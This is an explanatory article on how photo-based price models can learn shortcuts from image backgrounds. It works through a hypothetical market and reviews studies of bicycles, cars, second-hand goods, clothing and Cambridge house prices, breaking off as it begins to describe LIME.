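# Background shortcuts in models that predict prices from photos

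## What a price model can learn from a photo

A price model is a machine-learning model that takes a photo, alone or with other data, and outputs a price or a price band. Researchers have built such models for vehicles, second-hand goods and houses. General-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, will also estimate the price of an object in a picture. eBay's Magical Listing tool analyses a seller's photos and produces a title, a description, a category and "even pricing suggestions", according to eBay's *Ensuring Small Businesses Benefit from the AI Revolution*. eBay extended the newest version to more sellers in November 2026, according to Morton (2026) in *eBay Promotes Existing Magical Listing AI As "New," Then Backtracks*. The tool's recommendations also rest on real-time transaction data, according to Value Added Resource's *Magical Listing Revisited*,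 but the photo still affects them because the tool uses it to identify the item.

A photo of an item for sale also shows its surroundings, such as a kitchen table, a studio wall or a street. The *background* is everything in the photo except the item being priced, and a model that receives the whole photo can learn to depend on it. Three claims are easily confused but need separate evidence: that backgrounds are correlated with prices in some market, that a particular model's output depends on the background, and that this dependence is a mistake.

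### From pixels to a number

A computer stores a colour photo as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue). A photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains about 150,000 numbers. A neural network passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures and shapes. Near the end, the network has reduced the photo to perhaps a thousand numbers, called features. A final step multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce a price, or often the logarithm of a price. A network that predicts price bands instead outputs a probability for each band. *AI Blue Book* (2018), an early paper on vehicle photos, built both kinds of model.

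Nobody writes the features by hand. Developers collect photos x₁, …, xₙ with known prices y₁, …, yₙ and adjust the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average error on those photos, for instance the mean squared error:

L(f) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

If a model extracts the same features from several photos, it has to predict the same price for all of them, and the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the average of their actual prices. So a network trained to minimize that error approximates the average price of the training items that share the features it extracts.

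The formula doesn't depend on where in the picture the information came from. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), makes this point about classifiers, which are models that output a category. Ordinary training doesn't take into account which attributes are the wrong ones, so a model will favour a wrong attribute that is strongly tied to the label and relatively easy to learn. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, a sociological study by Bell and Wang (2026), notes that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. One of these functions bases the price on the boots, another on the floor under them, and a great many on both.

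### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A *core feature* is a property of the item that the developers intend the model to use, such as the make of a watch or the wear on a heel. A *spurious feature* is a cue that correlates with price in the training data but that the developers do not intend the model to use, and the correlation may not hold in new data. A *shortcut* is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on because it is easy to extract. A dataset can contain many spurious features even if a given model relies on none of them. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and later data, which can arise when sellers adopt a new photo style.

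Bell and Wang retell a medical case in which researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The researchers found that the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position helped the network predict how common the disease was. The state of the lungs was the core feature, and the token was a spurious feature that became a shortcut. X-rays from a fourth hospital would bring a distribution shift.

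Developers apparently can't find spurious features by looking for the weakly predictive ones. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured the mutual information between groups of features and the labels in several datasets. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions, superficial visual features were about as informative as the facial expressions.

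### Why backgrounds go with price

Amazon requires a pure white background (RGB 255, 255, 255) for a listing's main image, according to its *Non-white background* help page. Off-white and grey backdrops fail, and Amazon may suppress the listing from search until the seller supplies a compliant image. Alternate images may show a real environment. In *Product Photography Standards*, the staff account Dougal_Amazon restated the rules for 2026 and added that the product should fill 85 to 100% of the frame, with no props that the buyer will not receive. Some sellers objected in the replies, including one whose white rolls of labels look like toilet paper on a white background. Another said that Wayfair and Walmart accept other backgrounds for main images. If so, a model trained on photos from several sites could use the background to tell the sites apart and learn any price differences between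 them.

eBay's photos are more mixed. Millions of its sellers are private individuals and small businesses who may have no professional photographer or editing software, writes Luk, in *eBay Uses Computer Vision to Enable Sellers to Create Cleaner Images*, and the background is often clutter on a kitchen table, a closet door or a store shelf. Buyers notice such things. For *Understanding Image Quality and Trust in Peer-to-Peer Marketplaces* (2018), Ma, Mezghani and colleagues had crowd workers rate nearly 25,000 photos of shoes and handbags from LetGo, a second-hand marketplace. Uneven backgrounds made a good rating less likely, much more so for handbags than for shoes. Whether the background was light or dark made no significant difference.

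None of this measures whether white backgrounds go with higher prices. Ma and colleagues control for price when they predict sales, but they do not report how backgrounds vary with it. The link is a plausible inference, because a professional seller has a studio and probably stocks newer and more expensive goods, while a casual seller is more likely to be selling things they no longer want. In some categories the link could well be reversed. For example, a trader may photograph thousands of $5 phone cases on white, while a private seller photographs one expensive handbag on a bed.

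There is better evidence that photo styles can change quickly. eBay has offered automatic white backgrounds since 2020 and improved the feature in 2023, according to eBay's *Background Enhancement Tool Turns Any Photo Into a Studio-Quality Product Image*. The newer tool described there also places the item in an AI-generated scene, so used hiking boots can appear in rugged country. The change would not reach all photos evenly. According to Luk, the 2020 software scores how easily it can separate the item from its surroundings, and offers automatic clean-up only when the score is close to 100%. A dark shoe on a pale floor might get a white background automatically, while a grey jumper on a grey sofa would need touching up by hand.

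### A market with white backgrounds

In a hypothetical market, half the items cost $200 and half cost $100. Sellers photograph 90% of the $200 items and 10% of the $100 items on a white background. Half of all photos therefore have a white background, and 90% of those show a $200 item.

A model that receives only the background does best by predicting the average price of items on that background. This is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = $190 for a white background and 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 100 = $110 for any other. In both cases the model is $10 off for nine items in ten and $90 off for the tenth, which gives a mean squared error of 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900 and a root-mean-square error of $30. Guessing the market average of $150 every time would always be $50 off, for a mean squared error of 50² = 2500. The background-only model therefore has a respectable R², the share of the variation in price that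 it accounts for, of 1 − 900/2500 = 0.64.

Now suppose every seller switches to a white background, while the items and their prices stay the same. The model predicts $190 for everything, which is $10 off for half the market and $90 off for the other half. The mean squared error rises to 4100, and its root to about $64. R² falls to 1 − 4100/2500 = −0.64, and a negative R² means the model does worse than guessing the average.

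Developers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing, but this would not have revealed the problem, because test photos from the old market would have had the same pattern of backgrounds and the same $30 error. A model that uses the shortcut can even do better on such a test. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between spurious correlation and test loss for a family of regression models, which implies that spurious correlations can improve performance as long as the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

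A real network can also use the item's appearance, but this helps less than one might hope. Suppose appearance correctly distinguishes expensive items from cheap ones 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the background. A model that uses appearance alone outputs $180 for an expensive-looking item and $120 for a cheap-looking one. A model that combines both cues optimally outputs about $197 for an expensive-looking item on white and $131 for the same item elsewhere. For a cheap-looking item, it outputs about $169 on white and $103 elsewhere.

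| Model | Error, old market | R² | Error, all white | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the average | $50 | 0 | $50 | 0 |
| Background only | $30 | 0.64 | $64 | −0.64 |
| Appearance only | $40 | 0.36 | $40 | 0.36 |
| Appearance and background | $27 | 0.70 | $54 | −0.18 |

A developer who picks the model with the lowest test error in the old market will pick the combined one, and after the switch it does worse than guessing the average. The background would have nothing to add only if appearance settled the price completely. (Even then a network might use it, because networks tend to favour cues that are easy to extract.)

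The old data contain a clue in the cheap items that happened to be photographed on white. They make up 5% of the market, too few to dominate the average error. The combined model prices them at about $175 on average, against $108 for cheap items on other backgrounds, whereas the appearance-only model gives $132 in both cases. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a similar comparison on text classifiers, as a screen before it generates altered examples. It takes examples where a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the label associated with the cue more often than it does when the cue is absent. This comparison needs no new data, but for prices it would be only a hint, because the cheap items that a seller bothers to put on white may really be the better ones.

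### The swap ratio

The more direct test is to show the model the same item in two settings. For settings A and B, the *swap ratio* of a price model f is

exp( mean[ log f(item, A) − log f(item, B) ] )

where the mean runs over the items tested. For a single item this is just the predicted price in A divided by the predicted price in B. Averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean of these ratios, so a doubling and a halving cancel out and a $10 ring counts for as much as a $10,000 one. In the invented market, moving items from another background to white gives a swap ratio of 190/110 = 1.73 for the background-only model, about 1.58 for the combined model and exactly 1 for the appearance-only model.

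We cannot make these distinctions from the correlation between background and predicted price. A perfect appraiser that ignores the background and always outputs the true price has a swap ratio of 1, but its outputs still have a correlation of 0.8 with white backgrounds because true prices do. Any accurate model will show some correlation for the same reason. Conversely, once every seller has switched to white, the background no longer varies and the correlation cannot be computed, yet the combined model depends on the background exactly as much as before.

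Bell and Wang describe a popular view that a relationship is causal if changing one variable also changes the other. A fixed set of training data does not allow such changes, but anyone who can run a finished model can replace a photo's background and run the model again. Ye and colleagues describe a similar idea, counterfactual invariance, which concerns how a prediction behaves when someone changes part of the input. Replacing the background can show that it affects the predicted price, but not whether it affects what buyers pay.

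A swap ratio of 1 can result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out, so the spread across items is worth reporting too. The two photos should differ only in the setting, since a rough cut-out edge or a change of lighting will also affect the ratio. The model's prediction should be compared with its prediction for another photo, preferably a neutral one, rather than with the item's true price, because a model may overprice an object in any setting. Lee (2026) gives this last piece of advice in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, a study of one necklace that uses almost the same measure.

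### What counts as spurious

A swap ratio of 1.58 describes how a model behaves. Whether that behavior is a mistake depends on what the model should be doing, and researchers disagree about that.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, though it may still be useful for prediction. In Bell and Wang's example, the brightness of the night correlates with the range of the tides because the phase of the moon drives both. Changing the tides would not brighten the night, but a model might predict tides from brightness reasonably well. Similarly, white backgrounds would help a model predict prices without affecting them if professional sellers both own studios and stock more expensive goods.

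Machine-learning researchers rarely use "spurious" in a causal sense. Bell and Wang coded 287 papers, many under more than one heading, and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers, a spurious correlation was one that fails to generalise to new data, and in 104 it was one that is irrelevant to the task. In 80 it was one that does harm, and in 53 it was one that a human would not use. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intends.

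Ye and colleagues list backgrounds among the "non-essential" features of an image. Bell and Wang trace that assumption to image classification, which gives each photo one label. Their example is a photo of a person posing proudly with a fish, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The person is irrelevant only because the photo's official label is "tench", a kind of fish.

A price depends partly on the item and partly on the sale. An insurer estimating what a necklace would cost to replace has no use for the wall behind it, but someone predicting how a particular listing will do might, because the photo is part of the listing. In Ma and colleagues' eBay data, listings with better photos had somewhat higher odds of selling (1.17 times for shoes and 1.25 times for handbags) at a given price, time on the site and number of views. In a separate experiment, people trusted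 a mock marketplace most when it showed good amateur photos, less with stock images and least with bad photos. A tidy photo may also be evidence about the seller, if people who photograph things carefully also look after them, though that link is conjecture. Some designers do treat the seller as fair evidence. The system in *Vision-based Price Suggestion for Online Second-hand Items* (2020), for example, takes the prices of the seller's past sales as an input. *AI Blue Book* proposes that sellers use its model to choose their photos, which would work only if the model responded to photographic style.

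A white background may have indicated something about a seller when it took a lamp and a roll of paper, but it indicates less now that it takes a tap on a phone. If a pricing tool rewards white backgrounds, it also gives sellers a reason to adopt them, which makes the cue less informative. So a feature can be relevant to the task and still fail to generalise. Until the cue fails, a casual seller with a cluttered table may get a lower suggested price for the same item and accept it, and the sale may then join the next set of training data. This is speculation about how such a tool would behave, but the incentives seem clear enough.

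Even with better algorithms, people will still have to decide which factors a model should ignore. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a way to recover a spurious factor from the changes training makes to a model's weights, without labels for the factor. In practice, a person must still inspect the output and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove it.

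For a house, the first step is to decide what counts as the item. A buyer gets the street along with the building, so the trees and the condition of the neighbouring houses are legitimately part of the price, even though they would be background in a photo of a lamp. A car parked outside isn't part of the sale, but it may still indicate who can afford to live there.

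## Vehicles and second-hand goods: accurate models with little testing of the background

The item for sale is easier to define for a bicycle or a car than for a house, because the buyer doesn't also get the street it stands in. Several teams have trained price models on photos of vehicles, clothes and second-hand goods, and some of these models are very accurate. But hardly anyone seems to have tested how much of that accuracy depends on the background.

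### Bicycles on solid backgrounds

Richard Yang, Steven Chen and Edward Chou of Stanford University collected two sets of photos for *AI Blue Book*. The larger set came from an online bicycle valuation database and contained 21,843 side views on solid backgrounds. For the smaller set, they took car prices from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle and searched Google Images for each model and year with the words "Angular Front View". After cleaning, they had 1,400 cars. Their target was the manufacturer's suggested retail price, so two photos of the same model and year should have the same correct price, regardless of wear.

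They shuffled each set, trained on 90% of it and tested on the rest. Their simplest models were linear regressions, either on hand-designed measurements of edges or on features from VGG-16, a network already trained to recognise objects. Their "transfer" models kept the layers of an existing network fixed and trained a new layer on top. They also designed their own network, PriceNet, with about 1.2 million weights. They trained it from scratch on the bikes but started from existing weights for the cars, because they had too few car photos.

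| Model | Bikes: root-mean-square error | R² | Cars: root-mean-square error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average | $1,810 | 0 | $76,240 | 0 |
| Linear, edge measurements | $1,275 | 0.50 | $41,898 | 0.70 |
| Linear, network features | $1,055 | 0.66 | $37,809 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16 transfer | $747 | 0.83 | $12,364 | 0.97 |
| SqueezeNet transfer | $720 | 0.84 | $10,577 | 0.98 |
| PriceNet | $263 | 0.98 | $11,587 | 0.98 |

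PriceNet's predictions for bikes were off by $165.87 on average. How good that is depends on the range of prices, which the paper gives as $70 to $17,000 where it describes the data but $70 to $1,700 beside the results. The first range must be right, because always guessing the average price gave a root-mean-square error of $1,810. If every bike cost between $70 and $1,700, that guess could never be off by more than $1,630.

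These networks are long out of date, but their evaluation raises questions that apply to newer models too. One is whether near-identical bikes ended up in both the training and test sets. A random split doesn't prevent this. If the database has two photos of a bike model and one is in the test set, there is about a 90% chance that the other is in the training set. With three photos, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is about 99%. A network could then do well by recognising a bike model it has seen before and reproducing its price.

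To show that their classifier could cope with different angles, the researchers gave it two photos of the same bike, and it chose the correct price band both times. They don't report whether either photo was in the training data, or how many bikes appear more than once. PriceNet's large advantage over the transfer models on bikes could come from learning to recognise individual bike models, or from training every layer and so producing better features for pricing. The table doesn't show which.

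Recognising the model is a good way to price a bike, but if PriceNet does this, the test would overstate how well it handles models it has never seen. The background could also help PriceNet recognise a bike, since even a solid background can differ between photos. If one brand's photos had a slightly greyer backdrop or wider margins, these would help to identify the brand. It is unclear from the published description of the data whether the photos varied in this way.

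It would help to know whether the cars' prices were correlated with the source of their photos. A search for a new supercar might return the manufacturer's studio shots, while a search for an old hatchback might return snapshots from a dealer's forecourt, though this is a guess about what Google returned. Prices in this dataset run from $12,000 to $2,000,000, so a network that could only distinguish studios from forecourts might already do better than guessing the average. The researchers don't break down the photos by source, and with a test set of about 140 cars, each group would have been small.

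### Covering one patch at a time

The Stanford researchers did try to find out what their networks were using. In their sliding-window test, they covered a square of 28 by 28 pixels with the network's average pixel value and compared the new predicted price with the original one. They repeated this across the whole photo to make a heatmap. On one children's bike, covering the training wheels raised the predicted price by $150.

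This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the input and saw the output change. It is also reassuring, since training wheels are part of the item and a sensible sign of a cheap bike. But a network can respond to both the training wheels and the background, and the sliding window is poorly suited to detecting a response to the background.

The reason is that each square covers only one sixty-fourth of the photo. The background-only model from the hypothetical market predicts $190 on white and $110 elsewhere. Suppose its output rises evenly with the share of the background that is white, and the background takes up 40 of the 64 squares. Covering one of these squares lowers the predicted price by at most $80/40 = $2. The heatmap would look almost blank over the background, even though the model uses nothing else. If the network can recognise a studio photo from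 any one white corner, covering a single square would have no effect. A single square can hide most of the training wheels, so the test detects reliance on small parts more easily than reliance on large, uniform areas.

A change in the predicted price may also be partly due to the covering square itself, because the researchers trained their networks on randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and blurred photos, but not on photos with blank squares. LIME, a related method that researchers have applied to house prices, hides many patches at once, which helps with uniform areas but still produces images unlike the training photos.

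The other two methods in *AI Blue Book* produce attribution maps, which mark the regions of an image that most affected the output. Saliency maps show how strongly the score for a price band responds to a tiny change in each pixel. They highlighted the seat, handlebars, gearbox and brakes of bikes, and the logo, body outline and wheels of cars. Class activation maps, which use one of the network's later layers and are coarser, highlighted similar parts, along with convertible tops and doors. These are sensible parts to base a price on. However, the response to a tiny change in a white pixel reveals little about what would happen if the whole backdrop turned brown, and *AI Blue Book* shows only a handful of examples, without counting how often each part was highlighted across the test set.

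A solid background is easy to recolour, so anyone with the trained network could have changed every backdrop to the same grey, then to white, and compared the predicted prices for the roughly 2,200 test bikes. The researchers don't report doing this.

### Cars cut out and cars cropped

Another approach is to remove the background before training. *DVM-CAR* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) released 1,451,784 photos of cars with the background removed, covering 899 car models. The photos came from British classified adverts, and the team started with more than six million. They used one network to find the car in each photo, then discarded photos with unexpected contents and cropped the rest. They used a second network to keep only exterior shots from eight standard angles.

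Huang and colleagues removed backgrounds to comply with European data protection law and to make the photos easier to use for people who study car design, not to prevent shortcuts. Alongside the photos, they publish details of about 270,000 used-car adverts, including asking prices, but they don't report a model that predicts price from a photo. Their closest example is a network that predicts how modern a car looks, using the year of registration as a guide. They don't compare any model's results before and after removing the background. Akkurt's system, described in *End-to-End AI and Computer Vision Automation for Used Vehicle Image Analysis* (2025), also places each car on a white background, but it then identifies parts and damage and does not estimate prices.

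A model trained on images of cars with the background removed can't use the driveway itself to predict prices. It might still learn something about the surroundings, because paintwork and windows reflect them, and a car photographed in a showroom is lit differently from one photographed at dusk.

In *Car Price Quotes Driven by Data* (2023), Dutulescu, Catruna and colleagues cropped less strictly and did train price models. Their final dataset contained 307,251 used-car adverts from Mobile.de in Germany, with about 1.6 million photos, and 15,011 from Autovit.ro in Romania, with about 59,000. They used a detector to draw a box around the car and dropped any photo in which the box filled less than 75% of the frame. The remaining photos still showed some background around the box and in its corners, but much less than a typical snapshot does.

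They also split the data by advert, so that photos from the same advert could not appear in both the training and test sets. This removes the most obvious duplicates, but a dealer with fifty adverts may photograph every car on the same showroom floor. If that dealer sells mainly expensive cars, a network could learn to associate the floor with a high price, which would improve its test score. A split by seller would be a stricter test.

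The best photo-only networks reached an R² of 0.82 in Germany and 0.69 in Romania, with mean errors of about €4,000 and €6,900. Training first on the German photos and then briefly on the Romanian ones raised the Romanian R² to 0.79. These scores need some caution because the researchers removed every advert whose price was more than one standard deviation from the average for its car model, including in the test data, which makes the remaining prices easier to predict. Their neural networks also predict how far a car's price is from the average for its model, and the researchers convert this to euros before scoring it. If the photo-only networks worked this way as well, their predictions also relied on the name of the car model, which by itself gives an R² of 0.57.

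A model that used only the listed details, such as mileage, year and equipment, did much better. In Germany, its R² was 0.95 and its mean error was about €2,010. Adding photos barely changed the German error, at about €2,030, and raised the Romanian error from about €2,230 to €2,370. Dutulescu and colleagues suggest that the listed data may already contain what the photos show.

The background could affect the combined model's prices even though adding the photo doesn't improve its average error on this data. When two inputs carry the same information, a network can use either or both. So it might rely partly on a showroom floor for something it could have learned from the mileage, and its price would then change if the seller moved the car outside. Dutulescu and colleagues leave the effect of different parts of the image to future work.

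*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to judge whether asking prices for used cars on the German site Mobile.de were reasonable. The model was given each car's asking price and run three times: with up to four photos, with the listed specifications, and with both. The researchers withheld the dealer's identity from the run with specifications only, but a photo can reveal it through a banner or a familiar forecourt. Comparing the runs therefore doesn't separate the influence of the car from that of the background.

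### A filter for cluttered photos

Second-hand goods are harder to price from photos because they come in so many kinds and sellers photograph them at home. *Vision-based Price Suggestion for Online Second-hand Items* describes a system for Xianyu, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers started with about a million items in 13 classes, from women's clothes to phones, and list complex backgrounds among the difficulties, along with blur, uneven light and photos that leave out essential information. (A photo of a closed laptop doesn't show how much memory it has.)

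They trained four networks on the whole photo to predict an item's category, brand, attributes and specifications, and used the networks' internal features as inputs for pricing. Other inputs were statistics of past sale prices for the whole site, for the category and for the seller. A classifier then decides whether the photo is fit for pricing, and only if it accepts the photo does a second model suggest a price. In one version, the two models train together to minimise

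(1/N) Σ C(xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + β · max(0, δ − (1/N) Σ C(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is the logarithm of the price at which item i sold, f(xᵢ) is the prediction, and C(xᵢ) is 1 if the classifier accepts the photo and 0 if it doesn't. The first term counts pricing errors on accepted photos only. The second is a penalty for accepting less than a share δ of them, without which the system could avoid all errors by rejecting everything. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

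With δ at 50%, the system accepted 50.08% of 97,580 test items, and the average absolute error in log price was 0.386. Assuming natural logarithms, this is a factor of about 1.47, so an item that sold for 100 yuan might typically get a suggestion of 68 or 147 yuan. The factor was 1.43 with δ at 30% and 1.51 with δ at 70%. In another version, the classifier learned to accept items whose log error was below a chosen threshold. Raising this threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the accepted share from 35% to 82% and the factor from 1.41 to 1.54.

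The filter's developers define a suitable photo by the size of the pricing error, so the filter does not necessarily guard against misleading backgrounds. The rejected examples they show are blurred, badly lit or uninformative. A messy table is not grounds for rejection if the predicted price is accurate, and a background that helps to predict the price in the training data could make a photo more acceptable.

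The hypothetical market shows how this could go wrong. Its combined model uses appearance, which is right 80% of the time, and background, which is right 90% of the time. The two agree for 74% of items, which are the expensive-looking ones on white and the cheap-looking ones elsewhere. A filter that accepts 74% of photos and minimises the error on them will choose exactly these, with a root-mean-square error of about $16, compared with $27 for all photos. It rejects the photos where appearance and background conflict, such as those of cheap-looking items on white, which would have exposed the shortcut.

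Now every seller switches to white backgrounds. The filter accepts all the expensive-looking items, which are half the market, and the model prices them at about $197, but one in five is really a $100 item. The error on accepted photos rises to about $44. It is unknown whether anything like this happened on Xianyu. Testing it would require comparing accepted and rejected photos by background, or photographing a set of items in two places.

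It is also unclear how much of the system's accuracy comes from the photos, because the developers don't report how well past sale prices would do alone. They do compare different ways of extracting visual features. Their four networks had a log error of 0.386, compared with 0.401 for a single network trained directly on price.

The companion system in *Price Suggestion for Online Second-hand Items with Texts and Images* (Han, Yin and colleagues, 2020) deals with cluttered backgrounds more directly. Its network first detects the item in the photo and then extracts features from the detected item. This should reduce the influence of the surroundings, though a detected region can still include some of them. The system also adds the seller's description, and its pricing model weights the photo and text separately for each item because their relative usefulness varies between goods. When the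 text gets most of the weight, a misleading background may have less effect on the suggested price.

### Clothing and the meaning of a high R²

Economists use price models for a different purpose, which is to compare prices over time even when the products change. A *hedonic* model makes this possible by treating a product's price as the combined value of its characteristics. If this year's coats cost 5% more but are warmer, the model estimates how much of the increase is due to the warmth. Traditionally, experts chose the characteristics and recorded them by hand.

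Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, replaced the experts with neural networks. They used data on tens of millions of clothing products that Amazon itself sold between 2013 and 2018. One network converted each product's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another, ResNet-50, did the same for its photo. A third network used both embeddings to predict the product's price in every month. On products held back for testing, its monthly R² was between 80% and 90%. A linear model reached 30 to 45% using only Amazon's product categories, and 55 to 65% using the embeddings.

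The researchers also checked for near-duplicates. They treated each size and colour of a garment as a separate product, so a blue jacket could have been in the training data and the same jacket in black in the test data. Amazon records which products are variants of each other. Only 2.93% of the roughly 2.6 million test products had a variant in the training data, and removing them reduced R² by about 0.001. The Stanford bicycle study has no such check. The Amazon result shows that a random split isn't necessarily a problem, and that its effect depends on how many variants there are and how the developers divide them between the training and test data.

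Bajari and colleagues conclude that the embeddings can account for up to 90% of the variation in price. This figure is an R², which is computed only from predicted and actual prices, so it doesn't show what information the model used. The input includes the brand name and full description as well as the photo, and the photo's embedding summarises the entire frame, including the background. Photos helped when the model had nothing else, but they added "very little" once it had the text. The researchers name better use of images and explanations of the model's prices as open problems.

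The background is probably less of a concern here than in most markets, since Amazon's rules require a white one for the main image. But the photos can still differ in other ways, such as lighting or whether a person is wearing the garment, and these differences matter for how economists interpret the model. Bajari and colleagues show that the slope of the price function can measure what buyers would pay, on average, for a little more of some characteristic. Their argument assumes that the characteristics available to the model are independent of those that only the buyer can see. If expensive fabric tends to come with expensive photography, and the description doesn't mention the fabric, the model would attribute some of the fabric's value to the photography.

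A gradual change in photo style could bias a price index. If all sellers hired better photographers, a model that had learned to associate good photos with quality might give the same goods higher quality estimates, and the index would understate inflation. This is conjecture, and the effect on the Amazon model would probably be small because photos add so little to it. An index built from images alone would be more vulnerable.

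Clothing models that use only photos are much less accurate. In *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E-Commerce Text Listings from Images*, Singh (2025) trained one on 14,200 listings of women's clothes from several shopping sites and got an R² of 0.476. The model learned to predict price together with attributes such as neckline and fabric. A two-step system, in which one network predicts twelve attributes from the photo and a second model sets a price from those attributes alone, had an R² of only 0.352.

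So the photos contained information about price that the twelve attributes did not. Singh suggests that this information includes craftsmanship, subtle signs of the brand and how well the garment hangs. These are plausible, but the attributes also omit the background, the pose and the lighting. Differences in photo style between the shopping sites could also contribute. Retraining the direct model on cut-out garments would help to distinguish these explanations. If its R² fell towards 0.352, much of the extra information was outside the garment.

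### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a trained price model's error or output with and without the background in photos of vehicles or other goods. Lee's study of a necklace comes close, but it tested general-purpose vision-language models rather than a model trained on market prices.

A developer could train one model on full photos and another on cut-outs, then compare their errors to measure how much useful information the background adds to the item's appearance in that market. Or the developer could measure the swap ratio of a single trained model, which shows how much that model relies on the background. A car model that also receives the mileage and year might have the same error whether it is trained on full photos or cut-outs, and still have a swap ratio well above 1.

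Deleting the backgrounds from photos would probably increase the error of a model trained on full photos. This could be because the model had relied on the background or because it had never seen a car in empty space, and the test would not distinguish between the two. Replacing one realistic setting with another partly avoids this problem, and developers can use the same technique in training to make a model less reliant on backgrounds.

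The cars in *DVM-CAR* are already cut out, so a researcher could paste each one into photos of a showroom, a driveway and a car park, and run all three versions through a model trained on ordinary adverts. The researcher would have to match the light and edges carefully, and include a version with the car pasted into a second, similar driveway to measure how much pasting alone changes the predicted price.

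## House prices from street photos: how much the model looks at cars and trees

Because a house's price partly reflects its street, a model that uses the trees or neighbouring buildings in a street photo may be doing what its developers want. In *Towards Accountability in Machine Learning Applications*, Wan and Lindenthal (2022) used photos of houses in Cambridge, England, and measured how much of the area that most influenced the model's output lay on cars, trees and parts of the building. The studies of vehicles and second-hand goods include no comparable measurement. Researchers are still building such models. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026) describes one that combines photos with text and listed details.

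### What a buyer gets along with the house

There is good evidence that a property's surroundings contain information about its price. In *Take a Look Around*, Law, Paige and Russell (2018) predicted house prices in London from standard housing attributes, then added street-level and aerial images. The street images typically didn't show the property, and the property filled only a small part of the aerial images. The images still improved the predictions, and the aerial images helped more than the street images. They suggest that buyers may care more about an attractive neighbourhood than an attractive street.

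Before testing any models, Wan and Lindenthal asked professionals what they look for in a photo. Architects said that doors, windows, roof shape and building materials help them judge a house's age, and that trees and cars should be ignored. Estate agents said that trees and expensive cars help them judge its value, because these suggest a pleasant, affluent neighbourhood. The researchers therefore trained one classifier to recognise a building's age and style and another to help estimate its price, and checked whether the two differed in the same way as the architects and estate agents.

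The agents' advice covers things connected to the sale in different ways. A street tree will still be there when the new owner moves in. A neighbour's car is evidence about people who will probably stay. The seller's car will leave with the seller, and a passing van may have nothing to do with the street. A classifier that responds to cars may not distinguish between these cases.

### Hedonic regression and the unexplained part of the price

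Wan and Lindenthal's price system starts with a hedonic regression, a simpler relative of the hedonic model for clothing. They used the formula

log(price) = α + β₁ log(distance) + β₂ log(area) + β₃ log(volume) + β₄ new + year + district + ε

where distance is measured to the city centre, area and volume describe the building, and "new" is 1 for a new building and 0 otherwise. The year and district terms allow for general differences in price between years and between 69 small districts. The regression chooses the values of α, the βs and the year and district terms that minimise the sum of squared errors. The residual, ε, is what remains of a house's log price after the formula has accounted for everything else.

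The data came from official records of 26,841 sales of 15,855 buildings between 1995 and 2018, excluding flats and leasehold properties. The regression used 21,186 of these sales, leaving out the test houses and sales without a predicted architectural style, and had an R² of 0.864. Other things being equal, a house twice as far from the centre sold for about 30% less, one with 10% more floor area sold for about 4.6% more, and a new house sold for about 23% more.

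The formula doesn't include the number of bedrooms, the state of the roof or the size of the garden. If it values a house at £300,000 and the house sells for £360,000, the residual is log(1.2), or about 0.18. The house might have sold for more because it's unusually well kept, because it's on the best street in its district, or because two buyers badly wanted it. A photo could help identify the first two reasons.

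The researchers sorted the houses into fifths by residual, from those that sold for much less than the formula predicted to those that sold for much more. They matched 13,448 street photos with each house's most recent sale. They used an existing network, Inception, to reduce each photo to 2,048 features, then trained a classifier to predict the house's fifth from those features. They kept 2,791 photos for testing.

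The classifier wasn't very accurate. On average, it identified about 37% of the houses in each fifth, compared with 20% for random guessing. Going by the paper's definitions of its accuracy measures, the classifier found 89% of the houses in the top fifth, but only 34% of the houses it placed there belonged there. It must have placed about half of all houses in the top fifth. It found only 11% of the houses in the middle fifth.

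Adding the photo model's prediction to the regression reduced the root-mean-square error in log price from 0.2229 to 0.2078 (6.8%). A typical error in price fell from a factor of about 1.25 to 1.23. Architectural style seems to account for little of this gain. Adding style without the photo model's prediction reduced the error only to 0.2169, and then adding the prediction reduced it to 0.2018. So the photos mostly contributed something else, such as the condition of the house, its size or its surroundings.

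These errors also give a rough idea of how much the photo changes the estimated price. If the usual arithmetic of regression applies, the photo's contribution to log price has a standard deviation of √(0.2229² − 0.2078²), or about 0.08. For a house at the average sale price of £260,000, this is about £21,000. This figure includes the effect of everything in the photo, including the house, and the researchers don't report how much of it is due to cars.

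### How LIME finds the decisive patches

Wan and Lindenthal used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to find out which parts of the photos mattered. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, which requires running the model but not access to its weights.

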